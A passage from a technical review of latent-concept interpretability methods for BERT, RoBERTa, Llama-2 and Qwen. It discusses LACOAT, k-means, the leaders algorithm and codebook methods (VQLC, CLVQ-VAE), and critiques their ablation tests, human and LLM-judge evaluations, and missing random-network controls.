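Accuracy is higher in the embedding layer because all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in the last layer to its vectors lying in a narrow cone, which puts many clusters close together. The high accuracy for the top five choices supports this explanation.

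Still, LACOAT shows the reader only its top-ranked cluster. In the last layer of the BERT sentiment model, this differs from the cluster given by Ward's method about a third of the time. If both clusters contain positive reviews, the mismatch may do little harm, but the explanation can still describe the wrong kind of praise. Showing several candidate clusters with their probabilities would let the reader see how uncertain the choice is.

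The clusters may also differ between models for reasons unrelated to the prediction. RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa gave the same correct answer for one input, but one model's cluster contained many words about finance and the other's contained mostly units of measurement. (The preprint by Yu and colleagues and the later version differ on which model had which cluster.) Yu and colleagues interpret the different clusters as a sign that the models organize knowledge differently. The difference might also come from where the algorithm stopped merging clusters, since a broad cluster in one model could correspond to several narrow ones in the other.

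### What people thought of the explanations

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations for 50 predictions, of which 28 were correct and 22 wrong. The table shows their combined answers. Where there are three numbers, they stand for "helps", "neutral" and "hinders".

| Question | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 28 yes, 0 no | 20 yes, 2 no | 0.35 |
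| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 27 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 | 0.41 |
| Does ChatGPT's text help you understand it? | 16 / 10 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 2 | 0.61 |
| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | 17 yes, 11 no | 5 yes, 17 no | 0.47 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | 17 yes, 11 no | 6 yes, 16 no | 0.80 |

Annotators found the cluster helpful for 44 of the 50 predictions and ChatGPT's description of it helpful for only 17. The descriptions were meant to make the clusters easier to understand, but fewer than half were accurate.

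For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly replied that there was no relation. Yu and colleagues write that most annotators found this a hindrance, although the table lists 19 of the 22 texts as neutral. Both may be true, because the researchers averaged the annotators' answers, and "helps" and "hinders" average out to "neutral".

They suggest that such a reply might still serve as a warning. In normal use it would produce many false alarms, because only about 5% of the predictions of BERT's sentiment model are wrong, compared with nearly half in this sample. If inaccurate descriptions were the warning sign and occurred as often as in the table, about 42 wrong predictions and 371 correct ones would trigger the warning among 1,000 ordinary predictions, so it would be right only about 10% of the time.

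The annotators' favourable judgements of the clusters also lack a control. They knew the prediction when they judged the cluster, and a group of positive reviews naturally looks helpful next to the prediction "positive". A random cluster from the same class might have scored just as well.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), including two of LACOAT's creators, used a harder test in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Fourteen people guessed which sentiment the model had predicted for 19 film-review sentences, seeing only word clouds and not the sentences or predictions. They were right 54.14% of the time with LACOAT's clusters, barely better than chance, and 78.20% of the time with clusters from the team's new method, which compresses vectors into a learned set of codes.

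The word clouds may still have contained information about sentiment. The participants agreed with one another moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59, so they were not guessing at random. The model had misclassified about half of the sentences in the study, so a cloud that reflected the review's true sentiment would lead people to the model's prediction only about half the time. Something like this may have happened, and it would still count against LACOAT, which is meant to explain the model's output.

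The test may underestimate LACOAT, however, because the clusters came from a layer below the last. For RoBERTa, Garg and colleagues used layer 8, where Yu and colleagues had found that 259 of 400 clusters mixed positive and negative sentences. The test also used only 19 sentences, so the gap between the two methods is four or five sentences.

### Comparison with two other methods

Yu and colleagues also compared LACOAT with integrated gradients alone and with COCKATIEL, a method by Jourdan and colleagues that explains a classifier through concepts extracted from its internal vectors. Four annotators scored all three explanations for 100 samples from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful), with ties allowed. They rated LACOAT at least as good as both alternatives in 85%, 72%, 77% and 87% of cases.

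These figures look better than they are because ties count in LACOAT's favour. If the annotators had chosen every score at random, LACOAT would have done at least as well as both alternatives in

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 52\%$$

of cases. The three terms correspond to LACOAT getting a score of 1, 2 or 3. All four annotators were clearly above this level, so they did see some advantage.

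The displays weren't equal, though, because annotators saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers but only one layer for each of the other methods. Yu and colleagues wanted to show each method in its best form, which is reasonable for a practical comparison. But we can't tell from the result whether people preferred LACOAT for its clusters or because it gave them more information. Showing important words from three layers in the integrated-gradients display would help separate these explanations.

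### Removing a cluster from the prediction

Even a convincing explanation can be wrong about what the model computed. To test this, Yu and colleagues changed the vector from which RoBERTa makes its prediction. Let $z$ be the start marker's vector in the last layer and $\mu_C$ the mean of the training vectors in its assigned cluster $C$. They replaced $z$ with

$$z' = z - \mu_C$$

and let the model predict again. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length as $\mu_C$ and averaged the results over five of them.

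| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the cluster mean | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the clusters are crucial to the model's decisions. The cluster mean clearly matters more than a random vector, but a random vector is a weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Subtracting a random vector therefore hardly moves $z$ along the direction that separates positive from negative. Subtracting the mean of almost any group of real sentences would probably have a larger effect, especially if all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

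### Would the mean of the whole class do the same?

The results for sentiment and toxicity have a simpler possible explanation, which Yu and colleagues don't discuss. It is an inference from their figures, not an experimental result.

A vector normally lies fairly close to the mean of its cluster, so subtracting that mean leaves a vector close to zero, whether the sentence is positive or negative. The final part of the model then receives similar input for every sentence and may assign nearly all of them to the same class.

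The sentiment dataset contains about 9,400 positive and 8,600 negative sentences. If all predictions became positive, accuracy would be about 52%, and about 48% of predictions would change. The observed values, 55.91% and 43.98%, are close to this. The toxicity results would fit too if the test data contain about as many toxic comments as harmless ones, but Yu and colleagues don't report the proportions. Random guessing after the subtraction would give similar figures, so a breakdown of predictions by class would help distinguish the two explanations.

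Such a collapse wouldn't require any information specific to the cluster. In RoBERTa's sentiment model, 95% of final-layer clusters belong to a single class. The mean of one of these clusters can be split into three parts:

$$\mu_C = \mu_{\text{all}} + (\mu_{\text{class}} - \mu_{\text{all}}) + (\mu_C - \mu_{\text{class}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the mean over all sentences and $\mu_{\text{class}}$ is the mean over sentences of the cluster's class. Only $\mu_C - \mu_{\text{class}}$ reflects what distinguishes the cluster from others of the same class, such as praise for the actors instead of the plot, and only this part adds information beyond the predicted label.

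In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the first number represents sentiment and the second the topic. The means of the four clusters are:

- praise for acting: (4, 2)
- praise for plot: (4, −2)
- criticism of acting: (−4, 2)
- criticism of plot: (−4, −2)

The model predicts "positive" whenever the first number is above −0.5, regardless of topic. A favourable sentence about acting at (4.3, 2.1) becomes (0.3, 0.1) after subtraction and stays positive. A critical sentence about acting at (−4.2, 1.8) becomes (−0.2, −0.2), and its prediction changes to positive. With equal numbers of both kinds, half of the predictions change. Subtracting the class means, (4, 0) and (−4, 0), has the same effect on the predictions. The ablation would seem to confirm that "criticism of acting" explains the output, even though the topic of acting had no effect on it.

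The decisive control would therefore subtract the class mean instead of the cluster mean. If about 44% of sentiment predictions still changed, the experiment would show only that the start marker's vector contains the class, which we already know because the model reads the class from it. If far fewer changed, the clusters would carry additional information that the model uses. Subtracting the mean of another cluster from the same class would be a further check. The most direct test would subtract only $\mu_C - \mu_{\text{class}}$, though this might affect the model's confidence without changing the predicted label.

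Later results fit the simpler explanation. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* repeated the experiment on RoBERTa with three ways of forming clusters, but removed only the direction of the cluster mean from the vector. If a model is almost certain and then loses all information about the class, its confidence should fall by about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. The average change in confidence was between 0.47 and 0.50 on the two-class tasks and about 0.72 on a four-class news task. The three methods gave nearly the same values, which suggests that the exact boundaries between clusters mattered little. In Llama-2, LACOAT's clusters changed confidence by only 0.03 to 0.08, so the large effect doesn't extend to every model.

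Garg and colleagues ran a control closer to the one needed. They compared removing the assigned concept with removing another concept their method had found, chosen at random from those in use. Removing the assigned concept had a larger effect in 8 of 9 settings, so its direction matters more than a randomly chosen learned direction. But they didn't require the other concept to belong to the same class, so the class could still account for the difference.

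The inference task doesn't fit the simpler explanation. If all its predictions moved to one of the three labels, accuracy should fall to about a third, assuming the labels are equally common. Accuracy stayed at 82.08%, even though 82% of RoBERTa's final-layer clusters for this task match a label. Yu and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over several concepts. Another possibility is that some clusters mix start markers with ordinary words, which puts their means far from the start markers' vectors. Comparing the lengths of $z'$ and $z$ in each task would show whether subtraction leaves only a short vector.

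None of these experiments tests the idea that motivated LACOAT, which is that a model uses a particular facet of a word such as "trump". Yu and colleagues removed clusters only from the start marker's vector in the last layer, where the words no longer affect the output directly. To test the idea, they would have to change the word's own vector in an earlier layer. For example, they could shift the vector of "trump" from its surname cluster towards its verb cluster, run the remaining layers, and check whether the prediction changes as it does when the sentence uses "trump" as a verb.

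## Faster ways to find the clusters: k-means, the leaders algorithm and vector quantization

The usual programs for Ward's method store the distance between every pair of vectors, so most latent-concept studies cluster only 200,000 to 250,000 word occurrences and discard the rest. Three alternatives need a smaller table of distances or none at all. The leaders algorithm merges nearby vectors before Ward's method starts. K-means compares vectors only with cluster centres. Vector quantization trains a small neural network to learn the centres.

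### Condensing nearby vectors first

The leaders algorithm goes through the vectors once, in any order. A vector within a chosen distance $\tau$ of an earlier one becomes its follower, and the earlier one becomes a leader. The algorithm then replaces each connected group of leaders and followers with its average, and Ward's method clusters these averages.

If $M$ averages replace $N$ vectors, the table of distances grows with $M^2$ instead of $N^2$. The first pass can still take time proportional to $N^2$, because it may compare each vector with every earlier one. Hawasly and colleagues sped up this pass with an approximate search for neighbours. They adjusted $\tau$ until their 800,000 to 920,000 vectors were reduced to 220,000 to 250,000 averages, about as many as Ward's method can handle in 500 GB. The leaders algorithm therefore let them use more text but saved little memory.

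Condensing also reduces the influence of frequency. In the invented "trump" example, the merge cost was 80 for 10 surnames and 10 buildings, but 15.2 for 19 surnames and one building. If the surnames and the buildings are each condensed to a single average, and the program counts each average as one vector, the merge cost is 8 in both cases. Ward's method then no longer absorbs the rare facet more readily than the common one.

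The result depends on $\tau$ and on the order of the vectors, since a different order produces different leaders. Hawasly and colleagues give one result per setting, so we don't know how much the order matters.

### K-means

K-means alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest of $K$ centroids and moving each centroid to the average of its vectors. Neither step can increase the total spread, but the algorithm can still stop at a poor solution. Take the six occurrences of "trump" again, with the verbs at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the surnames at (6, 0) and (7, 0), and the buildings at (6, 4) and (7, 4). If k-means starts with $K=3$ centroids on the two verbs and the first surname, each verb gets its own cluster and the surnames share one with the buildings. The third centroid moves to (6.5, 2), and after that nothing changes. The total spread is 17, whereas separating the three uses would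 give 1.5. Researchers therefore run k-means from several starting points (Hawasly and colleagues used ten) and keep the result with the lowest spread.

In each round, k-means computes the distance from each of $N$ vectors to each of $K$ centroids. With 906,000 vectors and 600 clusters, that is 544 million distances, compared with 410 billion pairs for Ward's method. K-means doesn't need to keep the distances between rounds, so its memory use grows in proportion to $N$.

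### Better clusters, or just more data?

To compare the algorithms, Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict part-of-speech tags and clustered the word representations from its last layer. Alignment is the share of clusters that match a tag, and coverage is the share of tags that match at least one cluster. Memory use and processor time are averages over the last three layers.

| Method | Vectors | Alignment | Coverage | Memory | Processor time |
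|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours |

The time for the leaders algorithm does not include the search for $\tau$. If its memory use keeps growing quadratically, as seen earlier, Ward's method would need more than 6,000 GB to cluster all 906,000 vectors.

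Switching to k-means on the same data raised alignment by 12.4 percentage points but left coverage unchanged. Using the larger sample raised alignment by another 8.1 points and produced all of the increase in coverage. With semantic tags, k-means also gave higher alignment on the same data, at 58.8% against 46.8%. The difference was smaller with CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours, at 70.5% against 67.2%.

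Two features of the test may favour k-means. First, a model trained to predict tags probably gathers the words for each tag into compact groups in its last layer, which k-means is good at finding. A base model's vectors may be less compactly grouped. Second, a cluster needs more than five distinct words to count as a match. Ward's method produced more small clusters, with a median of 275 words compared with 319 for k-means, so it may have had fewer matches because of this rule.

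The leaders algorithm had a higher combined score than k-means for CCG supertags in layers 10 and 11. Its alignment was 79.0% against 75.2% in layer 10, and 78.3% against 75.3% in layer 11. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that a tree of clusters suits these tags because the tags are built from smaller parts. But the leaders algorithm scored lower in layer 12, the only layer where the researchers compared the methods on equal data. Its advantage in layers 10 and 11 could therefore come from the tree or from the condensing step. In XLM-RoBERTa, the leaders algorithm and k-means scored almost the same on part-of-speech tags.

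### Whole datasets and phrases

With k-means, researchers no longer have to filter out words to save memory. In Llama-2, filtering words by frequency halved the sample and roughly halved coverage. The filter changed the kinds of words in the sample as well as their number, so the drop in coverage, which Hawasly and colleagues take as evidence that scale matters, may not be due to size alone. Clustering a random half of the data would isolate the effect of size.

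They also clustered phrases of two to five words in a version of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment. A reviewer's opinion often depends on a whole phrase, such as "the acting is great", which a cluster of single words can miss. The k-means clusters contained many more phrases than those from Ward's method, but k-means was also run on a larger sample, which contains more phrases. Some clusters were clearly positive or negative, though they didn't measure how well the phrase clusters match any category.

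### Are the clusters round?

Researchers disagree about whether k-means suits this kind of data, and members of the original BERT team are on both sides. Dalvi and colleagues found that the nearest centroid was a poor guide to cluster membership, and blamed irregular, non-spherical clusters. Two of them, Dalvi and Durrani, later joined Hawasly in recommending k-means, describing its clusters as medium-sized and spherical. A third, Sajjad, co-wrote *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. Its first version, from February 2026, argues that k-means often gives "shallow or frequency-dominated" concepts, and cites work suggesting that Euclidean distance may not fit these spaces and that k-means forces outliers into round clusters.

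Ward's method has much the same bias, because it also tries to keep the total spread low. But it never undoes a merge, whereas k-means moves any vector that is closer to another centroid. The irregular shapes that Dalvi and colleagues saw may therefore reflect the structure of BERT's space or be left over from early merges. Running k-means from the centroids of the finished Ward clusters would help show which. If the irregular shapes are meaningful, the new clusters should match fewer linguistic categories than before.

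Hawasly and colleagues' evidence that the clusters are round is a plot of their sizes, which doesn't show their shape. But the sizes matter too, because k-means tends to make clusters of similar size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compares clustering methods for finding a language's recurring words without labels. Word frequencies are very uneven, and bottom-up methods recovered the word types better than k-means in three languages. Facets of a word may be just as uneven, in which case k-means could split a common facet while merging rare ones. Comparing the clusters with broad part-of-speech tags wouldn't reveal this, because splitting nouns into several pure clusters doesn't lower alignment.

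### Learning a codebook

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* introduces a method of the same name, VQLC, which replaces the centroids with a codebook. The codebook is a list of vectors, here 400, that the method adjusts while it trains an encoder and a decoder. The language model itself stays unchanged. VQLC processes each vector $h$ in three stages:

1. The encoder adjusts $h$ slightly to make it easier to group.
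2. The quantizer replaces the result with a nearby codebook vector.
3. The decoder, a small transformer, tries to reconstruct the encoder's output from the codebook vectors for the whole text.

In the first version, the encoder computes

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{LN}(Wh + b),$$

where training sets the matrix $W$, the vector $b$ and the number $\alpha$, and LN rescales the transformed vector. Since $\alpha$ stays below 0.5, the original vector always has the larger weight. The later version uses a small non-linear network in place of $Wh+b$.

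During training, the first version's quantizer picks one of the five nearest codebook vectors at random, with closer ones more likely, so that more of the codebook gets used. After training, it always picks the nearest. The words assigned to the same codebook vector form a concept.

Each codebook vector follows the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. For codebook vector $v_j$, the method keeps a running count $n_j$ and a running sum $m_j$, and updates them after each batch of text:

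$$n_j \leftarrow \lambda n_j + (1-\lambda)\,c_j, \qquad m_j \leftarrow \lambda m_j + (1-\lambda)\,s_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of vectors assigned to $v_j$ in the batch and $s_j$ is their sum. The later version sets $\lambda$ to 0.99. If a codebook vector receives about the same number of vectors in every batch, each batch moves it 1% of the way towards that batch's average. After 100 batches with the same average, it has moved 63% of the way to that average. Without the encoder, the decoder and the random choice, this procedure would be close to k-means on a stream of data.

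The encoder and decoder learn by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \text{sg}(v) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z$ is the decoder's reconstruction, $v$ is the assigned codebook vector and $\beta$ is 0.25. The first term, the reconstruction loss, rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the encoder's output. The second, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards its codebook vector. The symbol sg means that this term treats $v$ as fixed, so that only the moving average changes the codebook.

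A codebook vector stops moving if it is never the nearest one to any encoder output. If this lasts for 100 training steps, the later version moves the unused vector to the position of an encoder output that is far from its nearest codebook vector. For RoBERTa on news articles, this step raised the share of predictions that changed in the ablation test (described below) from 83.4% to 87.9%.

The later version also starts with a spread-out codebook. It first picks the encoder output farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. This covers the space well but tends to pick outliers. For Qwen on news data, a random start worked better.

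Like k-means, VQLC assigns every vector to the nearest of $K$ centres, so each vector belongs to only one concept. Much of the criticism of k-means therefore applies to VQLC too, although it changes the space somewhat before grouping the vectors, and its first version compares their angles instead of Euclidean distances.

### What the codebook saves

The first version of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compares memory use on samples of 10,000 to 300,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers. Ward's method needed about 300 GB for 200,000 tokens and ran out of the available 512 GB before reaching 300,000. VQLC used about 50 GB for 300,000. Its running time should grow almost in proportion to the number of tokens, because each round compares each token only with a fixed number of codebook vectors.

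K-means is the more relevant comparison because it had already solved the memory problem. It needed less than 14 GB to cluster Hawasly and colleagues' 906,000 BERT vectors, which contain about 700 million numbers, slightly more than VQLC's largest sample. The studies used different hardware, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they don show that VQLC uses less memory than k-means, so the case for VQLC depends on the quality of its concepts.

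In the quality tests, the researchers kept the word filter that Yu and colleagues had used with Ward's method, including the limit of 20 occurrences per word. This makes the comparison fair, but the tests don't show whether VQLC improves with the larger samples it can handle.

### Ablation by orthogonal projection

To test whether a prediction depends on a concept, both codebook studies remove the concept's direction from the vector that represents the text. If $h$ is that vector and $v$ is the concept's vector, the result is

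$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$. The result, $h_\perp$, has no component in that direction but keeps everything in $h$ at right angles to it. The length of $v$ doesn't affect the result. Yu and colleagues instead subtracted the whole cluster mean, which can remove too much or too little. But projection, like subtraction, doesn't separate a concept from its class.

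The later version of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* measures how much this removal reduces a model's confidence and how often it changes the prediction. VQLC caused the largest change in confidence in 6 of 9 settings with RoBERTa, Llama-2 and Qwen. Adding BERT makes it 7 of 12, but the one win there was 0.749 against 0.748 for Ward's method. The share of changed predictions gives a less favourable picture:

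| Data | Model | VQLC | K-means | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | RoBERTa | **87.5%** | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| | BERT | 87.9% | 33.6% | **88.1%** |
| | Llama-2 | **35.4%** | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| | Qwen | 19.6% | **20.4%** | 19.0% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 45.6% | **48.2%** | 35.0% |
| | BERT | 48.0% | **51.9%** | 51.0% |
| | Llama-2 | **36.9%** | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| | Qwen | **8.3%** | 6.1% | 5.9% |
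| Toxicity | RoBERTa | 43.6% | 44.5% | **47.7%** |
| | BERT | 49.8% | **54.3%** | 50.6% |
| | Llama-2 | **13.6%** | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| | Qwen | **15.8%** | 15.0% | 15.7% |

VQLC has the highest value in six settings, k-means in four and Ward's method in two. Five of VQLC's six are with Llama-2 and Qwen, which generate text, but it leads clearly only with Llama-2 on film reviews and toxicity. With Qwen on toxicity, VQLC leads Ward's method by 0.1 percentage points, while its own results vary by 1.6 points between runs.

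The ranking also changed between versions of the paper. The first version measured how much accuracy a separate classifier lost when the concept's direction was missing. By that measure, k-means did best in 7 of 12 settings, including all 3 with Llama-2, and VQLC did best in the other 5. Both the method and the test changed afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the later improvement comes from better concepts.

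The test results also depend little on how finely a method divides the data. In RoBERTa on news, codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors changed the model's confidence by 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712. Removing a concept may mainly remove its class, which would also explain this result. A method could then do well on the test without finding useful distinctions within a class.

### Asking language models to judge

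Three language models, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, also ranked the concepts by how well they explained a prediction, using 50 samples in each of the 12 settings. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, Ward's method in three and k-means in one. For BERT on toxicity, VQLC's average rank of 1.72 was barely better than the 1.75 for Ward's method, and both varied by more than 0.1 between runs.

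In one example, Qwen classified a report about rising oil prices and a slowing economy as business news. VQLC's concept contained articles about oil prices, economic data and government bonds. The k-means concept mixed oil prices with the stock market, and the one from Ward's method covered jobless claims and factory orders. All three fit the label "business", but the judges had instructions to prefer concepts that match the text's specific topic.

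A concept can match the topic without being the reason for the prediction. None of VQLC's eight wins came from Llama-2, the model in which removing VQLC's concepts had the clearest advantage over the other methods. The judges' preferences also differed between versions of the paper: in the first, they preferred VQLC for all four models on film reviews but Ward's method for RoBERTa and BERT on both news and toxicity. The researchers shuffled the order of the explanations, but the prompt has a field for each method's name. Unless they also replaced the names with neutral labels, the prompt showed the judges which method they were rating.

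### A codebook that spans two layers

CLVQ-VAE, by Garg and colleagues, uses a similar codebook but gives its decoder the harder task of reconstructing a later layer's vectors from the quantized vectors of an earlier one. The earlier and later layers are 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 in Llama-2, and 32 and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

The method uses two layers because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so much of the information in layer 8 is still present in layer 12. Clustering each layer separately therefore finds the same concepts repeatedly. Codes that help predict layer 12 should capture the information that the network carries forward or builds on.

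The decoder can partly bypass the codes, however, because it also receives the original vectors from the lower layer. Garg and colleagues argue that these vectors supply the details, so the codebook can represent broader concepts. When they removed this shortcut, the codebook vectors became more alike in 8 of 9 settings, and ablating them had less effect in 7 of 9. The shortcut therefore seems to help, but with it, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the codes contain the important information.

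In the ablation test, Garg and colleagues found the most influential word in each text and removed the direction of its concept from the lower-layer vector for the whole text. They then measured how accurately a separate classifier could still identify the text's label. CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy the most in 5 of 12 settings. Ward's method did so in three, a codebook trained on one layer in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

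The second layer made a large difference in some settings. For RoBERTa on toxicity, removing a concept found by CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 61.3%, while removing one found by the single-layer codebook lowered it only to 90.2%. Ward's method lowered it the most, to 56.3%. But in three of CLVQ-VAE's five wins, its lead over the single-layer codebook was less than half a percentage point.

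In its most striking result, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the ablation must have reversed most of the classifier's answers, not just erased the sentiment.

One possible explanation is that projection overshoots. Suppose each vector has one number that is similar for all texts and another for sentiment, with values above 0 meaning "positive". A positive review has the vector (10, 2), and its most influential word belongs to a more strongly positive concept at (10, 4). Removing the concept's direction from the review's vector leaves about (0.7, −1.7), so the review now looks negative. A negative review at (10, −2) with a concept at (10, −4) changes to positive in the same way. The drop in accuracy would then depend partly on the angle between the two vectors, so a larger drop needn't mean that the model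 relies more on the concept.

Garg and colleagues also had four language models rate the concepts on a scale from 1 (poor) through 2 (fair) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82 and Ward's method 1.68, so all three averaged below fair. Both codebooks started from spherical k-means, which groups vectors by angle, for this test but from ordinary k-means for the ablation test, so CLVQ-VAE's two sets of results come from different codebooks. Garg and colleagues found that the ordinary start usually gave larger drops in accuracy, while the spherical start got slightly higher ratings.

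They also checked whether the same word gets different codes in different contexts, which is directly relevant to facets. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" got a code whose words came mostly from negative reviews when it appeared in a negative review, and one whose words came mostly from positive reviews when it appeared in a positive review. In the news data, "Sydney" had one code in a story about the Olympics and another in a story about a mining company. Depending on the model and dataset, between 28% and 76% of the content words they examined had different main codes for different labels.

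Some of these differences could be due to chance, because a word needed only ten occurrences to be included. If five of the ten come from positive reviews and five from negative ones, the most common code may differ between the two groups even when the label has no influence. Shuffling the labels among each word's occurrences would show how often this happens, but Garg and colleagues report a shuffled baseline only for how pure the codes are, not for how words divide between them.

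## Do the clusters show what the model uses? Stability, chance and sparse autoencoders

Ward's method returns 1,000 clusters whether or not the vectors contain any groups. Even if the groups are real, the network may not use the differences between them. One vector may also encode several properties at once, such as tense, topic and sentiment, while clustering gives each occurrence only one label. Researchers have mostly tested whether their results hold for other values of $K$. They have done much less to rule out chance or to show that a model uses the clusters.

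### Clusters in data without groups

If many points are spread evenly along a line, with no gaps, K-means with $K=2$ cuts the line in the middle. Each half has a quarter of the original variance, so the total spread falls by 75%. The average silhouette score is about 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 for the invented "trump" example at $K=2$, which did have gaps. A large drop in spread or a decent silhouette score is therefore weak evidence of real groups.

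One control is to randomly shuffle the values in each of BERT's 768 dimensions among the words. This preserves each dimension's mean and variance but breaks up the combinations of values that form each word's vector. Clustering the shuffled vectors would show how many matches the algorithm produces without those combinations. Neither Sajjad and colleagues nor Durrani and colleagues report such a test. The annotation study by Dalvi and colleagues can't replace it because they report no control with random groups.

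### Stable trends and stable clusters

Durrani and colleagues ran all their BERT experiments with 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 clusters, and the rest of their experiments with 600 and 1,000. They found the same patterns each time, and also when they loosened or tightened the 95% matching threshold. The second news sample that Sajjad and colleagues tried gave similar trends, apart from small differences in WordNet and LIWC matches.

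We can learn little about individual clusters from these checks, because the researchers compared how many clusters match a category, not which words are in them. Two runs could each have 130 clusters that match a part of speech without sharing a single cluster.

Running Ward's method again on the same vectors is no help, since it gives the same answer apart from ties. A better test would cluster two samples that share half of their occurrences, and check whether shared occurrences that are together in one clustering are also together in the other. The plain Rand index, the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, is nearly useless here. With $K$ equally large clusters, two unrelated clusterings agree on a share of about

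$$E = \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

of all pairs. For $K=1{,}000$ this is 99.8%, because nearly all pairs are in different clusters both times. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E}{1 - E}$$

An agreement of 99.9% then becomes a score of about 0.5, halfway between chance and identical clusters.

The closest thing to such a test is the comparison of code clusters before and after harmless edits, but it has no baseline for how much the clusters change when k-means is rerun without edits. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports results for three random seeds, but again only as scores, not as cluster memberships. The scores hardly vary between seeds, though they do depend on the codebook's starting vectors. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing a concept changed 45.6% of predictions when the codebook started from widely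 spaced vectors and 29.3% when it started from random ones, so at least some of the concepts must have been different.

### Untrained networks as a control

A cluster that also appears in a network with random weights isn't evidence of learning. Many clusters probably would appear there, because even an untrained BERT gives each token a fixed starting vector, so occurrences of the same word lie close together. Clusters of words that share a subword might appear too, since averaging subword vectors brings such words closer together.

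Matches with parts of speech are harder to get this way. If an untrained network kept each word's ten occurrences together but grouped the words at random, the clusters in Sajjad and colleagues' sample would average 25 different words, and almost none would match a part of speech. Words that share an ending such as "-ing" would still produce some matches.

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, used a related method to run an untrained control on BERT. They took 50 occurrences of each of 80 frequent words, and similar samples for parts of speech and other tags. They measured each layer's capacity, which is roughly the number of groups per dimension that a linear classifier can separate. For groups without any structure, capacity is 2 divided by the group size, or 0.04 for groups of 50.

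When Mamou and colleagues shuffled the labels, the capacity was close to this minimum. In the untrained model, it was higher than the minimum but lower than in the trained model's embedding layer, and it did not change across the random layers. So some of the separation comes from the fixed word vectors, and training adds more. But they chose the groups beforehand, so the result doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would find those groups.

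The most thorough test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, which also look for concepts in a model's vectors without using labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 units from each autoencoder, a language model described the texts that activate the unit, then used the description to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

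In the larger models, descriptions from random networks worked about as well as those from trained ones. They failed only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. A fixed starting vector per token is evidently enough to produce units that are easy to describe.

What did differ was how many tokens a unit responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a unit's activity that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

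$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A unit that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, because most units in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control.

Researchers could easily make the same comparison for clusters by counting the distinct words in each. Clusters of German towns or hockey teams would probably pass this test, since a random network would not place "Hamburg" near "Munich", except perhaps when they appear in similar sentences. Until someone runs the test, the best substitute is Durrani and colleagues' comparison of base and fine-tuned models, in which positive and negative clusters appeared only after training on sentiment. That comparison doesn't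 cover the grammatical clusters in base models.

### Present in the vector, used by the model

A vector can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish research on what representations contain from research on how a model uses them, and place their own work in the first group. Matching clusters to categories, however carefully, can't show whether the model uses that information. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes.

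Durrani and colleagues did this by taking words from the positive clusters of a sentiment model and putting each one in front of sentences that the model had classified as negative, and vice versa. They did the same with toxic and non-toxic clusters. The table shows how often the prediction changed, averaged over the five most effective clusters of each kind, with the range across the last three layers.

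| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
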